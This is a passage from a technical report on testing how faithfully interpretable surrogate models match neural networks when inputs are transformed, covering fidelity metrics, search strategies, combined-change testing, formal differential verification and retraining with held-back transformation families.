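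The two positions lead to different experiments on reworded prompts. On the stricter view, a tester would run the bare replacement model and the network on every rewrite and report how often and how far they differ. On the other view, the tester would repeat one intervention on the network for every rewrite and check whether it still has the predicted effect. Suppose that suppressing a feature stops a refusal on all ten rewrites of a request, while the replacement model predicts the wrong next token on five of them. The feature's role in those refusals is then well supported, but the replacement model would poorly predict the network's answer to an eleventh rewrite.

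## What a surrogate must match when the input changes

A surrogate can give a changed input the same label as the network and still misrepresent how the change affected the network's output. To measure this, let f be the network, g the surrogate, x a seed input and T a change, such as darkening a photograph by 40 levels. The network's output on the darkened photograph is f(Tx), and the surrogate's is g(Tx).

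A tester can compare the network and its surrogate by label agreement, output distance, excess disagreement and the response gap. Researchers already use the first two. This report proposes the other two, although closely related measures have been published under other names.

### Comparing labels and full outputs

Label agreement is the share of changed inputs to which both models give the same label. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) study how an attacker can copy a model by querying it. They define a copy's fidelity as the probability that its output is similar to the original's on inputs drawn from a chosen distribution. Label agreement on Tx is this fidelity when "similar" means having the same label and the inputs are drawn from the changed seeds.

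Two models can agree on almost every label while their other outputs differ widely. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested explanations that describe an image classifier's final layer through visual concepts, each with an importance for each class. When they replaced the correct importances with random numbers, a linear surrogate built from the explanation still chose the network's label for 97.5% of images. But the two models' class probabilities were 0.862 apart, on a scale from 0 to 1:

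distance = ½ × (sum of |pᵢ − qᵢ| over all classes i)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the network and the surrogate give to class i. In the earlier fog example, the network's confidence in "fox" falls to 0.55 and the tree's stays at 0.95, so the distance is 0.40 if "dog" is the only other class.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In the same study, a method called HU-MCD matched 99.7% of the network's labels and a sparse autoencoder matched 99.2%, but the autoencoder's probabilities were much closer to the network's, at a distance of 0.195 compared with 0.384 for HU-MCD.

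*ExplainReduce* (2025) uses the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities and so gives more weight to differences near zero. If one model gives a class a probability of 0 and the other gives it 0.1, that class adds 0.05 to the distance. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 add only about 0.002. This helps a tester detect when the surrogate gives zero or almost zero probability to a rare class that the network still gives some probability.

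A classifier calculates a raw score, or logit, for each class and then converts the scores to probabilities. Kumar and Ahuja measure errors in both. Probabilities can hide large errors in the scores of the losing classes, while raw scores vary so much between models that their errors are hard to interpret.

### Subtracting the difference that was already there

Some of the disagreement on changed inputs has nothing to do with the change. Even a second network trained in the same way will not match the first exactly. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the copier had all the training data and settings, yet the best copy reached a fidelity of only 93.4%, because training involves chance. A tester can allow for this by subtracting the disagreement on the unaltered seeds:

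excess disagreement = (share of changed seeds on which labels differ) − (share of unaltered seeds on which labels differ)

For the 8-bit copy of LeNet-1 on foggy images, the excess is 5.42% − 0.14%, or 5.28 percentage points. The excess is negative when a change brings the models closer together.

*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) also compares training data with shifted data. It tests LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods for explaining individual predictions, on models made of many decision trees. On bail records, LIME's fidelity fell from 0.73 to 0.61, and across three datasets the two methods lost 14% to 17% of their fidelity.

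Because T acts on the same seeds, a tester can also see which seeds caused the excess. Suppose the models disagree on 30 of 1,000 photographs before darkening and on 30 different ones afterwards. The excess is zero, but darkening created 30 disagreements and removed 30, so the tester should report both counts.

The response gap subtracts the earlier difference separately for each seed and uses the outputs instead of the labels:

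response gap = [f(Tx) − f(x)] − [g(Tx) − g(x)]

When a transformation T changes an input x, the response gap is the change in the network f's output minus the change in the surrogate g's. This equals [f(Tx) − g(Tx)] − [f(x) − g(x)], so the gap is also the amount by which T alters the difference between the two models' outputs. Positive and negative gaps can cancel out in an average, so a tester should average their absolute or squared values.

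For linear surrogates, the squared version already exists. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, score a list of feature importances Φ by its infidelity:

infidelity = average of (I · Φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

I is the amount subtracted from the input, and I · Φ is the change in output that the importances predict. If Φ contains the weights of a linear surrogate g, I · Φ equals g(x) − g(x − I), and the expression in the outer brackets is the response gap for Tx = x − I. Yeh and colleagues suggest changes such as adding noise and blanking out squares of an image, so a tester who wants realistic changes has to supply them.

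*CEBaB*, a collection of edited restaurant reviews by Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), comes closest to measuring the response gap under realistic changes. People rewrote 2,299 reviews to change one aspect, such as the food or the service, which produced 15,089 texts in all. The researchers compared the change in a network's output with the change that each explanation method predicted. One method, S-Learner, is a simple surrogate that predicts the network's output from ratings of four aspects of the meal.

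In Abraham and colleagues' study, the network outputs a list of class probabilities, so a change in its output has both a direction and a size. They compare directions alone, sizes alone, and both together. If an input change shifts 0.4 of the network's probability from "good" to "bad" but only 0.1 of the surrogate's, the directions match perfectly, but the surrogate underestimates the size of the change by three quarters.

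The best overall predictor was a simple baseline that found another real review with the same aspects as the edited one and ran the network on it. This baseline is a useful minimum standard, because a surrogate that predicts the network's output changes less accurately adds little.

### A difference that the labels hide

A model's margin for a class is the raw score of that class minus the highest score of any other class. The model chooses the class as long as its margin is positive. In this invented example, a change lowers the network's margin for its chosen class from 3.0 to 1.0:

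| | Network | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin on the seed | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Margin after the change | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Change in margin | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Distance from the network on the seed | – | 0.5 | 0 |
| Distance from the network after the change | – | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Response gap | – | 0 | −2.0 |

All the margins stay positive, so the labels never change and both surrogates have perfect label agreement. On the seed alone, B looks better because its margin equals the network's. But when the input changes, the network's margin falls by 2.0 while B's stays the same, which gives B a response gap of −2.0. Someone who relied on B would think the change was harmless, although it removed two thirds of the network's margin.

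Surrogate A can have a response gap of zero and still label some inputs differently from the network. Suppose the margins keep falling at the same rate as the change grows stronger. A's margin reaches zero at 1.25 times the original strength and the network's at 1.5 times, so between those strengths the labels differ while the response gap is zero. A tester should therefore report the output distance as well.

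The response gap also depends on whether the outputs are compared as margins or probabilities. With only two classes, the network's margins correspond to probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.73, and A's to 0.92 and 0.62. The network's probability falls by 0.22 and A's by 0.30, so the gap is 0.08 in probabilities but 0 in margins. Margins are the better choice when the surrogate imitates the network's raw scores. A decision tree usually gives only class shares, so a tester would have to compare probabilities.

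### DeepTest's tolerance without the human driver

When the output is a number, the tester must decide how large a difference counts as a failure. Tian and colleagues allowed DeepTest's networks a squared error, measured against a human driver's angle, of up to λ times their average on unaltered images. A tester of surrogates can put the network's output in place of the human's angle:

(f(Txᵢ) − g(Txᵢ))² ≤ λ × MSE_seeds

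MSE_seeds = (1/n) × sum of (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))²

This version is a proposal. It needs no human angles, and it still works when the change alters the correct direction.

It still has the original's weakness of giving a worse model a wider tolerance. On DeepTest's scale, where 1 stands for 25 degrees, a surrogate with an MSE_seeds of 0.01 may differ from its network by up to 5.6 degrees when λ is 5. A surrogate with an MSE_seeds of 0.0004 may differ by only 1.1 degrees. If both are 2 degrees off on a foggy image, only the one with the lower MSE_seeds fails. To compare surrogates fairly, a tester should hold them all to one fixed limit that suits the intended use, such as 2 degrees.

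The tester should also leave out DeepTest's second filter, which would discard the changes under which the surrogate fails most.

### When one or both models change their answer

Suppose the network and surrogate give a seed the same label. After the change, each model either keeps that label or switches to another:

| Network | Surrogate | Do the labels still agree? | What someone relying on the surrogate would get wrong |
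|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its label | Keeps its label | Yes | Possibly how close the network is to switching |
| Switches | Keeps its label | No | They would expect the network to be stable |
| Keeps its label | Switches | No | They would expect the network to switch |
| Switches | Switches | Only if both choose the same new label | Possibly the network's new answer |

A metamorphic test that expects the network's label to stay the same would flag every case in which the label changes, even when the surrogate switches to the same new label. But a surrogate succeeds when it matches the network's change. If darkness makes the network call a fox a dog, a surrogate tree that also calls it a dog has correctly shown a weakness of the network.

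The most dangerous mismatch is usually when the network's prediction changes with the input and the surrogate's does not. The surrogate has failed whether or not the network's new prediction is correct. If the input change preserves the correct label, the network has made a mistake that the surrogate hides. If the input change alters the correct label, as when darkening turns a day scene into a night scene, the network may have responded correctly, and the surrogate misses that response.

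### Why the surrogate should copy the network's mistakes

People use a surrogate to find out what the network does, so it should reproduce the network's mistakes rather than correct them. Jagielski and colleagues draw the same distinction for stolen models, between copies made for accuracy, which should give the right answer, and copies made for fidelity, which should reproduce the original's errors.

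The four measures and the rewritten tolerance don't use the correct label, so a tester can calculate them without knowing whether T preserves it. The reviews in *CEBaB* show why this is useful. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" deserves four stars, but only two if the lobster is terrible. A test limited to label-preserving changes would exclude this edit, even though a surrogate for a review classifier should respond to food quality.

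A surrogate can also learn from such edits. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained surrogates to match a network's output on original reviews and to predict its output, rather than people's ratings, on edited ones. In one version, the surrogate had to predict the output for an edited review from only the original review and a marker for the edit, such as "food becomes negative". These surrogates outperformed earlier methods on *CEBaB*.

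The change still has to be realistic. A tester may exclude a 30-degree rotation because a car's camera will rarely tilt that far. Large rotations were a problem for DeepTest because they could alter the correct steering angle, but that is not a reason to exclude them from a test of a surrogate.

A small surrogate can't copy every mistake a network makes. If the network mislabels a few scattered photographs for no common reason, matching them is not worth the extra branches in a decision tree. Copying a mistake that follows a pattern, such as calling most dark foxes dogs, is much more important because it can help someone predict the network's next mistake.

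### Faithful to the network or to the data

Someone who studies a surrogate to learn about medical costs may object to it copying the network's mistakes. Eshbaugh's insurance data support this concern, since the surrogate matched the network much better than it predicted the real costs.

High fidelity only weakly guarantees that a surrogate is accurate, even when the network is accurate. On any dataset, the surrogate's root-mean-square (RMS) error can be as large as the network's RMS error plus the RMS difference between the two models. The insurance network had an R² of 0.87. If its predictions vary about as much as the real costs, a fidelity of 0.92 guarantees only that the surrogate's R² is at least 0.59. The measured value was 0.67.

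Fidelity may not show which model is more accurate. Eshbaugh's housing surrogate had a higher typical error than its network in the middle income range (0.718 versus 0.519), but a lower one on the highest-income homes (0.841 versus 0.927).

These results are a reason not to use fidelity as evidence about houses or medical costs, but they are not a reason to stop using it to judge an explanation of the network. Across the restaurant reviews in *CEBaB*, changing the service from bad to good raised people's ratings by an average of 0.98 stars. The same kind of change raised a BERT network's predictions by 1.42 stars. A surrogate that explains the network should predict the 1.42-star increase, even though 0.98 is the better estimate of how much diners care about service.

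*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) finds the same conflict in methods that measure each input feature's importance, and concludes that the right choice depends on the application. A bank that wants to know why its network rejected a loan needs an explanation of the network. For a researcher studying what drives medical costs, an ordinary linear model fitted to the real costs is usually a better choice than a surrogate, since it predicted the insurance costs more accurately.

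Some surrogates have to pass both tests. Wu and colleagues suggest that their surrogate could replace the original network because it predicts ratings about as well and is easier to explain. Anyone who replaced the network would also need to check the surrogate's accuracy on real ratings, since users would then act on the surrogate's answers.

### Equal outputs from different mechanisms

A surrogate can match a network's outputs without matching the computation that produces them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if it also matches the network's internal mechanism step by step. All the measures above assess only behavioural faithfulness.

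Two models can agree on every tested input but differ on others, as the counting and nesting rules did for brackets. Testing more kinds of change can expose such differences, but no practical number of tests can rule them all out. Jagielski and colleagues describe small networks that give a non-zero output for as few as one in 256³ inputs (about 17 million). They also prove that deciding whether two networks always agree is NP-hard, even when all the weights are known, so no known method can do it efficiently for every pair.

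In other cases, the models give the same output for every input and differ only internally. With a common type of neuron, doubling the weights that lead into it and halving those that lead out leaves the network's output unchanged. That difference is trivial, but others affect the explanation of how the network works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines a small network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers found many circuits that reproduced the network perfectly, and several valid interpretations of the same circuit.

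In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, Diaoxuan He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a network with feedback loops and a chain without any, whose outputs after a fixed delay depended on the input in the same way. (This is not the He of the machine-translation study.) No number of input-output tests at that delay could tell the two systems apart. But a tester who recorded one internal unit, with some sensor error, could identify the system with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

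Trained networks that give the same answers can also differ internally. He and colleagues trained 30 networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and all reached 100% accuracy. The smallest group of units that carried the running answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A surrogate that used two units could give all the right answers and still be wrong about how most of these networks worked.

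This matters to someone who plans to modify the network or claims to know where it stores a piece of information, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict the network's outputs. One of the surrogates from Wu and colleagues keeps information about service in a chosen part of its internal state, and swapping that part imitates the network's reaction to a review edit about service. Even a response gap of zero on every edited review would not show that the original network stores the information in one place. To find out, a researcher would have to change the original network's internal activity and measure the effect.

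## Searching a transformation family and reading the result

A tester who compares a network with its surrogate needs to find changes that make their outputs differ, and to estimate how often such changes do so. Finding them takes a search, while estimating the rate takes a random sample. This procedure, a proposal assembled from published methods, does both:

1. Choose a transformation family and set its limits from the conditions of use, for example darkening a photograph by 0 to 100 levels.
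2. Decide what counts as a disagreement, including any tolerance, before running a test.
3. Set aside some seeds and at least one whole family, for use after any retraining.
4. Apply random changes to randomly chosen seeds and record how often the models disagree.
5. Search the family for disagreements that the sample missed, and look for the smallest change that causes each one.
6. Ask people to check some of the resulting inputs for realism.
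7. Report the rate and the search results separately, with the seeds, limits, distribution of changes and number of tests.

### Grid, random and gradient search

Grid search tries evenly spaced settings, and random search draws settings from a chosen distribution. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) describes a common form of random search, worst-of-k, which draws k settings and keeps the one on which the model performs worst. Gradient search calculates which way to move the setting.

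Suppose a network and its surrogate both label a photograph as a fox. As the tester darkens the photograph, the network's label changes to "dog" at a shift of 62 levels and the surrogate's at 69. The models disagree only at the seven whole-number shifts from 62 to 68.

| Search from 0 to 100 | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grid in steps of 10 | 11 | Misses: both labels are "fox" at 60 and "dog" at 70 |
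| Grid in steps of 5 | 21 | Finds the disagreement at 65 |
| Uniform random draws | 42 | Finds a disagreement with 95% probability |
| Every whole-number shift | 101 | Finds all seven |

Each random draw has a 7% chance of landing in the gap, so the probability that 42 draws all miss it is 0.93⁴², or just under 5%. A grid cannot miss a gap at least as wide as its steps. The tester doesn't know the gap's width beforehand, so the step size should equal the width of the narrowest gap that would matter in use.

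Even the grid in steps of 10 shows that both labels change between 60 and 70. The tester can then add tests wherever either model's label changes. One more test, at 65, reveals the disagreement, and five more near the middle of the remaining intervals place the two changes at exactly 62 and 69. This refinement fails only if a model's label changes and changes back between two grid points.

The number of tests in a grid grows quickly as parameters are added. Steps of 5 from 0 to 100 require 9,261 tests per seed for three parameters and 194,481 for four. Random search works better when only one parameter matters, since 42 draws are still enough if the models disagree in a band that covers 7% of that parameter's range. If the models disagree only when all three parameters fall within such bands, the region of disagreement covers 0.034% of the space, and random search needs about 8,700 draws.

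Published comparisons favour grid search for small transformation families. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports that grid search found the most damaging combinations of rotation and translation, a family with three parameters. A finer grid of 7,500 settings lowered the networks' measured accuracy only slightly further.

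Gradient search does badly on the same changes. According to *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), a network's loss rises and falls repeatedly as the image turns or moves, so a search that only follows the gradient upward can stop at a local maximum. In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026), a gradient method did no better than random search even with a single parameter, the roll of a camera in a turbulent aircraft. GeoRobust, which divides the whole range into regions and concentrates on the promising ones, found the worst cases at every roll limit from 2 to 30 degrees.

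GeoRobust needs only a model's outputs, so it would also work on a decision tree. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) used it to test large image classifiers on rotation, translation and scaling together. All these experiments looked for mistakes by one model or system. Settings on which two models disagree can be much rarer than settings that cause one model to make a mistake, so a grid that was fine enough for these experiments may be too coarse for comparing a network with its surrogate.

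### DeepXplore's objective with the setting as the variable

DeepXplore calculates a change for every pixel and then alters it to imitate a realistic effect. A tester can instead treat the transformation's parameter, θ, as the variable. Let T_θ(x) be the changed image, and let f_c and g_c be the probabilities that the network and the surrogate give to the seed's original class, c. The search then has two objectives:

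J₁(θ) = g_c(T_θ(x)) − λ × f_c(T_θ(x))

J₂(θ) = f_c(T_θ(x)) − λ × g_c(T_θ(x))

Raising J₁ pushes the network away from its original answer while the surrogate keeps its own, and raising J₂ does the reverse. The tester should run both searches on every seed, because either model may change first. In the fox example, J₁ is the relevant objective. These objectives leave out DeepXplore's neuron term, since a surrogate may have no neurons.

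The chain rule gives the direction in which to move θ:

dJ/dθ = sum over all pixels i of (∂J/∂pᵢ) × (dpᵢ/dθ)

The first factor is the effect of pixel i on the objective, and the second is the effect of the setting on that pixel. For brightness, the second factor is 1 for every pixel that is not at the limit of its range, so the result is the sum of the pixel gradients. This sum has the same sign as the average in DeepXplore's lighting rule.

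Contrast multiplies every pixel by α, so the second factor is the pixel's original value. Suppose four pixels have values of 10, 200, 50 and 100 and gradients of 0.4, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.3. The brightness derivative is 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the search brightens the image. The contrast derivative is 4 − 20 + 10 − 30 = −36, so a search over contrast would reduce the contrast.

The same method works for fog made with the formula p′ = p × t + A × (1 − t), where t = e^(−s × d). The derivative of p′ with respect to the density s is d × t × (A − p), so a search can adjust the density directly.

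Gradient search can still miss the fox disagreement. With the step size of 10 that Pei and colleagues list for DeepXplore, a search that starts at 0 moves from 60 to 70 without testing the values between them. A tester can reduce this risk by halving the step whenever either label changes.

The objective may also be highest where the labels agree. Suppose that, at a shift of 40, the surrogate gives "fox" a probability of 0.95 and the network gives it 0.60. With λ = 1, J₁ is 0.35. At a shift of 65, the surrogate gives 0.55 and the network 0.45, so with only two classes the labels differ, but J₁ is 0.10. A search that reaches 40 may stay there and miss the disagreement in labels, although the large difference in confidence may still interest the tester.

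If the surrogate is a decision tree, it has no useful gradient, so only the network's gradient can guide the search. When a transformation family has one or two parameters, a refined grid is simpler and more dependable than a gradient search. Gradients are more likely to help when the family has dozens of parameters and both models have usable gradients.

### Combined changes

A photograph taken at dusk may also be blurred, and two changes that are harmless alone may together make the models disagree. Three kinds of change at six levels each, including zero, give 216 combinations, and four kinds give 1,296. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) save work by running only the tests with at most two changes and predicting the results of the others.

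TestifAI runs 91 tests for three kinds of change: one without changes, 15 with one change and 75 with two. Each test measures how often a network classifies the changed inputs correctly. A random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 decision trees, learns from these results and predicts the results of the remaining 125 tests.

If the changes acted independently, testing each one alone would be enough, because the combined accuracy would be the product of the individual accuracies. Arif and colleagues give the example of three changes that leave accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, for a predicted combined accuracy of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. Testing the changes in pairs shows where the measured accuracy differs from the predicted product.

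The rule also assumes perfect accuracy on unaltered inputs, but one of the tested networks was right on 82.2% of them. For that network, three changes with no effect would each score 0.822, and their product would wrongly predict 0.555. Dividing each score by the unaltered accuracy, then multiplying the product by that accuracy, corrects the error. The error doesn't affect the random forest's predictions, which don't rely on the product.

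Across four image tasks and one language task, Arif and colleagues report an error below 7% in estimates averaged over many combinations, with 60% to 80% fewer runs of the network. Predictions were less accurate for the most severe combinations. The error in average accuracy reached 0.109 (about 11 percentage points) where all three changes were at level 3 or above. More than 90% of the errors for individual tests were within 0.1, but this includes the tests used for training. If all the larger errors fell on the 125 tests not used for training, about one in six of those predictions would be off by more than 0.1.

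To adapt TestifAI to surrogates, a tester could replace accuracy with the share of seeds on which the two models agree. The tester should then run the combinations with the lowest predicted agreement rather than rely on the predictions. A few randomly chosen three-way tests would also help, because some failures may appear only when all three changes are combined. Arif and colleagues found that three-way tests improved their predictions.

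Combining changes can also make an input unrealistic even when each change is within its own limit. Arif and colleagues flagged doubtful combinations using Kernel Inception Distance, which measures how far a set of changed images differs statistically from the originals. Driving scenes generally looked valid at scores up to about 0.06, but a recognisable small photograph and an unrecognisable one had the same score. A tester can use the score to decide which combinations people should check first.

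### Searches that keep finding the same weakness

A search that counts every disagreement as a success may spend most of its time on one kind of change. Yuan, Wang and Su showed this in *See the Forest, not Trees* (2024) with 1,988 image transformations, where most earlier work used about ten. A generative network produced 1,944 of them, including turning an animal's head and opening its mouth. For each network, the researchers included only transformations that could make it fail.

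The researchers ran searches that build each new change on earlier promising ones, as DeepTest does. After 10,000 attempts, the searches were still producing failures, but almost all came from transformations that had already caused one, and many of the 1,988 transformations had not yet caused any. The number of failing inputs was therefore a poor measure of how many weaknesses a search had found. That number did not rise when the researchers increased the available transformations from 10 to 1,000, and in many searches it fell.

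The remedy is to drop a transformation once it causes a failure. In most cases, the search then found all 1,988 in fewer than twice that many attempts.

This result depends partly on the choice of transformations. In ordinary testing, some families may never make the two models disagree, and a search that drops each family once it produces a disagreement would spend the rest of its time on those. A tester can avoid this by limiting the number of attempts per family.

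One failure also doesn't show how serious a weakness is. A surrogate that fails in nearly all fog and one that fails at a single fog density would both count as having one weak family. After the search finds the families that cause disagreements, the tester still has to measure each family's disagreement rate and find the smallest change that matters.

### Rates and search results

Suppose a tester independently draws 3,000 pairs, each consisting of a seed and a brightness shift, and the models agree on all of them. If the true disagreement rate is p, this result has probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.1%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1%. For n draws without a disagreement, the 95% upper limit is approximately 3/n.

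This limit applies only to the distribution the tester drew the seeds and shifts from. In the fox example, the disagreement rate is 7% when all shifts from 0 to 100 are equally likely. Suppose a real camera darkens only 2% of its pictures by more than 60 levels, and those shifts are spread evenly between 60 and 100. The rate for the same photograph is then 2% × 7/40, or 0.35%.

The draws must also be independent. Testing 100 shifts on each of 30 photographs gives 3,000 results, but they come from only 30 scenes. If no scene produces a disagreement, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 10% of scenes would produce one in the same test.

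Testing many families makes it more likely that at least one limit is wrong. For 20 families with 3,000 draws each, raising each limit from 0.1% to 0.2% gives the tester 95% confidence that all 20 are correct.

A search tests whether a disagreement exists anywhere within the limits, not how often disagreements occur. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, single networks were much more accurate on a random rotation and translation than on the worst one. Inputs found by a search should therefore never count towards the disagreement rate.

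An invented report on one family might look like this:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Family | Darkening by 0 to 100 levels, all equally likely |
| Random sample | 3,000 photographs on which the models agreed, with one shift each |
| Rate | 12 disagreements, or 0.4% (95% interval: 0.2% to 0.7%) |
| Search | Every whole-number shift on 200 other photographs |
| Photographs with a disagreement | 31 of 200 |
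| Smallest shift that caused one | 38 levels |
| First model to change its label | Network on 22, surrogate on 9 |
| Realism | People accepted 46 of 50 checked images |

The search found a disagreement on 15.5% of photographs, although the sampled rate was 0.4%. The figures are consistent if the models typically disagree at only two or three of the 101 shifts. A 0.4% rate may be acceptable to someone who uses the surrogate to predict individual labels, but anyone using it to find the exact level at which the network fails needs to know that the network usually changes its label before the surrogate does.

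### What formal verification adds

A camera's rotation can take any value, so a search always leaves untested angles between those it tries. Formal verification can prove that a property holds at all of them. DeepG, a verification tool from 2019, does this for geometric changes, as Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, explain:

1. Rotate the image by several angles within a small range. For each pixel, find one straight line that stays below its sampled values and another that stays above them.
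2. Calculate the fastest rate at which the pixel's value can move towards either line as the angle changes.
3. Use this rate to move the lines apart until they must contain the pixel's value at every angle in the range.
4. Calculate limits on the network's class scores for all images between the lines. If the right class must always score highest, no angle in the range can change the label.

In step 3, suppose a pixel's value is 2 levels above the lower line at the middle of a one-degree range, and this distance can shrink by at most 6 levels per degree. Half a degree away, the value could be 1 level below the line, so DeepG moves the line down by 1.

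The limits include images that no rotation can produce, so a failed proof doesn't mean a harmful angle exists. Smaller angle ranges give tighter limits. On handwritten digits rotated by up to 30 degrees either way, DeepG certified 86% of images with ranges of 6 degrees and 98% with ranges of 1 degree.

Cohen and colleagues, at Airbus and the French research centre ONERA, replaced DeepG's slow repeated calculations with ones that a graphics processor can run in parallel. Their version, Super-DeepG, certified the same share of rotated images in much less time:

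| Images | Rotation, either way | Certified | DeepG, seconds per image | Super-DeepG, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30° | 98% | 210.72 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10° | 65% | 2,389.70 | 7.58 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 5° | 18% | not practical | 3.73 |

Part of the speed-up comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. Yang, Laurel and colleagues had already built a fast verifier for graphics processors and used it to check a driving network (*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, 2022). The verifier works best on networks trained for it. Cohen and colleagues could certify only 23% of images with it on the CIFAR-10 network in the table.

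A tester can use such proofs to compare a network with its surrogate, without a tool built for pairs of models. If one proof shows that the network keeps its label over a range of angles and another shows that the surrogate keeps the same label, the two models agree throughout that range. But these proofs cannot cover ranges in which both models change their labels, where the tester most needs to know whether they change together.

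#### Proofs about two networks

Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, prove that the outputs of two similar networks differ by less than a chosen amount on every input in a region:

|f′(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in X

Calculating limits for each network's output separately gives loose limits on the difference between them. Suppose f(x) = 2.1x and f′(x) = 2x, with x between −1 and 1. The separate ranges are −2.1 to 2.1 and −2 to 2, which would allow a difference as large as 4.1. But both functions receive the same x, so the true difference is 0.1x and never exceeds 0.1.

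ReluDiff pairs each neuron in one network with its counterpart in the other and calculates limits on their difference, layer by layer. If the final limits are too wide, it tests some concrete inputs for a counterexample. If it finds none, it divides the input region and tries again. The result is a proof, a counterexample or, when time runs out, no answer.

Paulsen and colleagues compared networks with copies whose weights had 16 bits instead of 32. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties, while neither of two tools designed for single networks proved more than 413. On handwritten digits, the results depended on the network's size and on how many pixels could change:

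| Hidden neurons | Proved when every pixel may change by 3 levels | Proved when three pixels may take any value |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| 1,024 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| 4,096 | 22 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

A realistic transformation may be easier to verify than independent changes to every pixel, because its result depends on only a few numbers. Super-DeepG adds the transformation to the network as a first layer. Putting the same layer in front of both networks would let a tool such as ReluDiff divide a range of angles instead of hundreds of pixel values. This is a proposal, and the two networks would still need the same structure.

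That requirement excludes most interpretable surrogates, since a decision tree has no neurons to pair with the network's. Network size is also an obstacle. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) notes that deciding whether two networks' outputs always stay within ε of each other is coNP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. The paper instead checks for equal labels only where the prediction is confident. This is easier to prove but can miss many disagreements, since models often disagree where their confidence is low.

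#### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Recent work extends these methods but has not removed the limits on structure and size. *MUC-G4* (2025) reuses parts of a proof about the original network when verifying a compressed copy. This worked better for quantized networks than for pruned ones, and according to the paper, overall performance may be unsatisfactory. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) builds on a tighter method for tracking differences between two networks, but that method still requires both to have the same structure.

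*SimCert* (2026) offers probabilistic guarantees for compressed networks and says existing verifiers of network pairs do not support current pruning methods. Paulsen and colleagues designed ReluDiff to handle pruned connections, which it can treat as weights of zero. Removing whole neurons is harder to handle because it leaves some neurons in the original network without a counterpart.

A result in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) is more useful for interpretable surrogates. If every class score of a pruned network is within τ of the original's throughout a region, their margins differ by at most 2τ. The original therefore chooses the same class wherever the pruned network's margin is above 2τ. The same holds for any surrogate whose class scores are within τ of the network's. With τ = 1, a surrogate margin of 3 means that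 the network's margin is at least 1, but a surrogate margin of 1.5 is too small to guarantee that the two choose the same class.

It is difficult to prove that τ holds for every input in the region. The largest difference in a random sample is not enough, because an untested input could have a larger one.

### Why retraining needs families held back

A tester can retrain the surrogate on the inputs where it disagreed with the network, using the network's outputs as labels. The surrogate should then match the network better on those inputs, but it may match less well under other changes. This is especially likely with a small decision tree. If the tree can have only 20 branches, any new branch for dark photographs has to replace one that handled something else.

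Yuan and colleagues observed a similar effect when they retrained eight networks on all the failing inputs their searches had found. The overall loss fell for every network, but the loss on about 30% of the transformations rose, mostly on those that had supplied few failing inputs.

A higher loss doesn't always mean more mistakes, so the researchers also measured how often random changes from each transformation made a network fail. The failure rate for the worst transformation rose in seven of the eight networks, and its average across all eight rose from 81.2% to 93.0%.

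One cause is that the loss averages over inputs. If fog supplies 900 disagreements and blur supplies 100, fog has nine times the influence on the retraining. Yuan and colleagues corrected this by calculating a separate loss for each transformation and weighting the losses equally, which reduced the average worst failure rate to 62.3%. A tester can do the same for a surrogate, but only for families included in the retraining.

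Testing the retrained surrogate on new photographs with the same kind of change shows whether the improvement extends beyond the photographs used in retraining. To check whether it extends to other kinds of change, the tester needs a transformation family not used in the search or retraining. After retraining on dark and foggy images, for example, the tester might use blur or a small camera rotation. Contrast would be a weaker choice because, like darkening and fog, it mainly changes pixel values without moving or blurring the scene's edges.

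The tester should compare the surrogate's agreement with the network on the held-back family before and after retraining, using the same seeds and settings. If the result leads to another round of retraining, later results on that family are no longer independent evidence, and the tester needs a different family for the next check.
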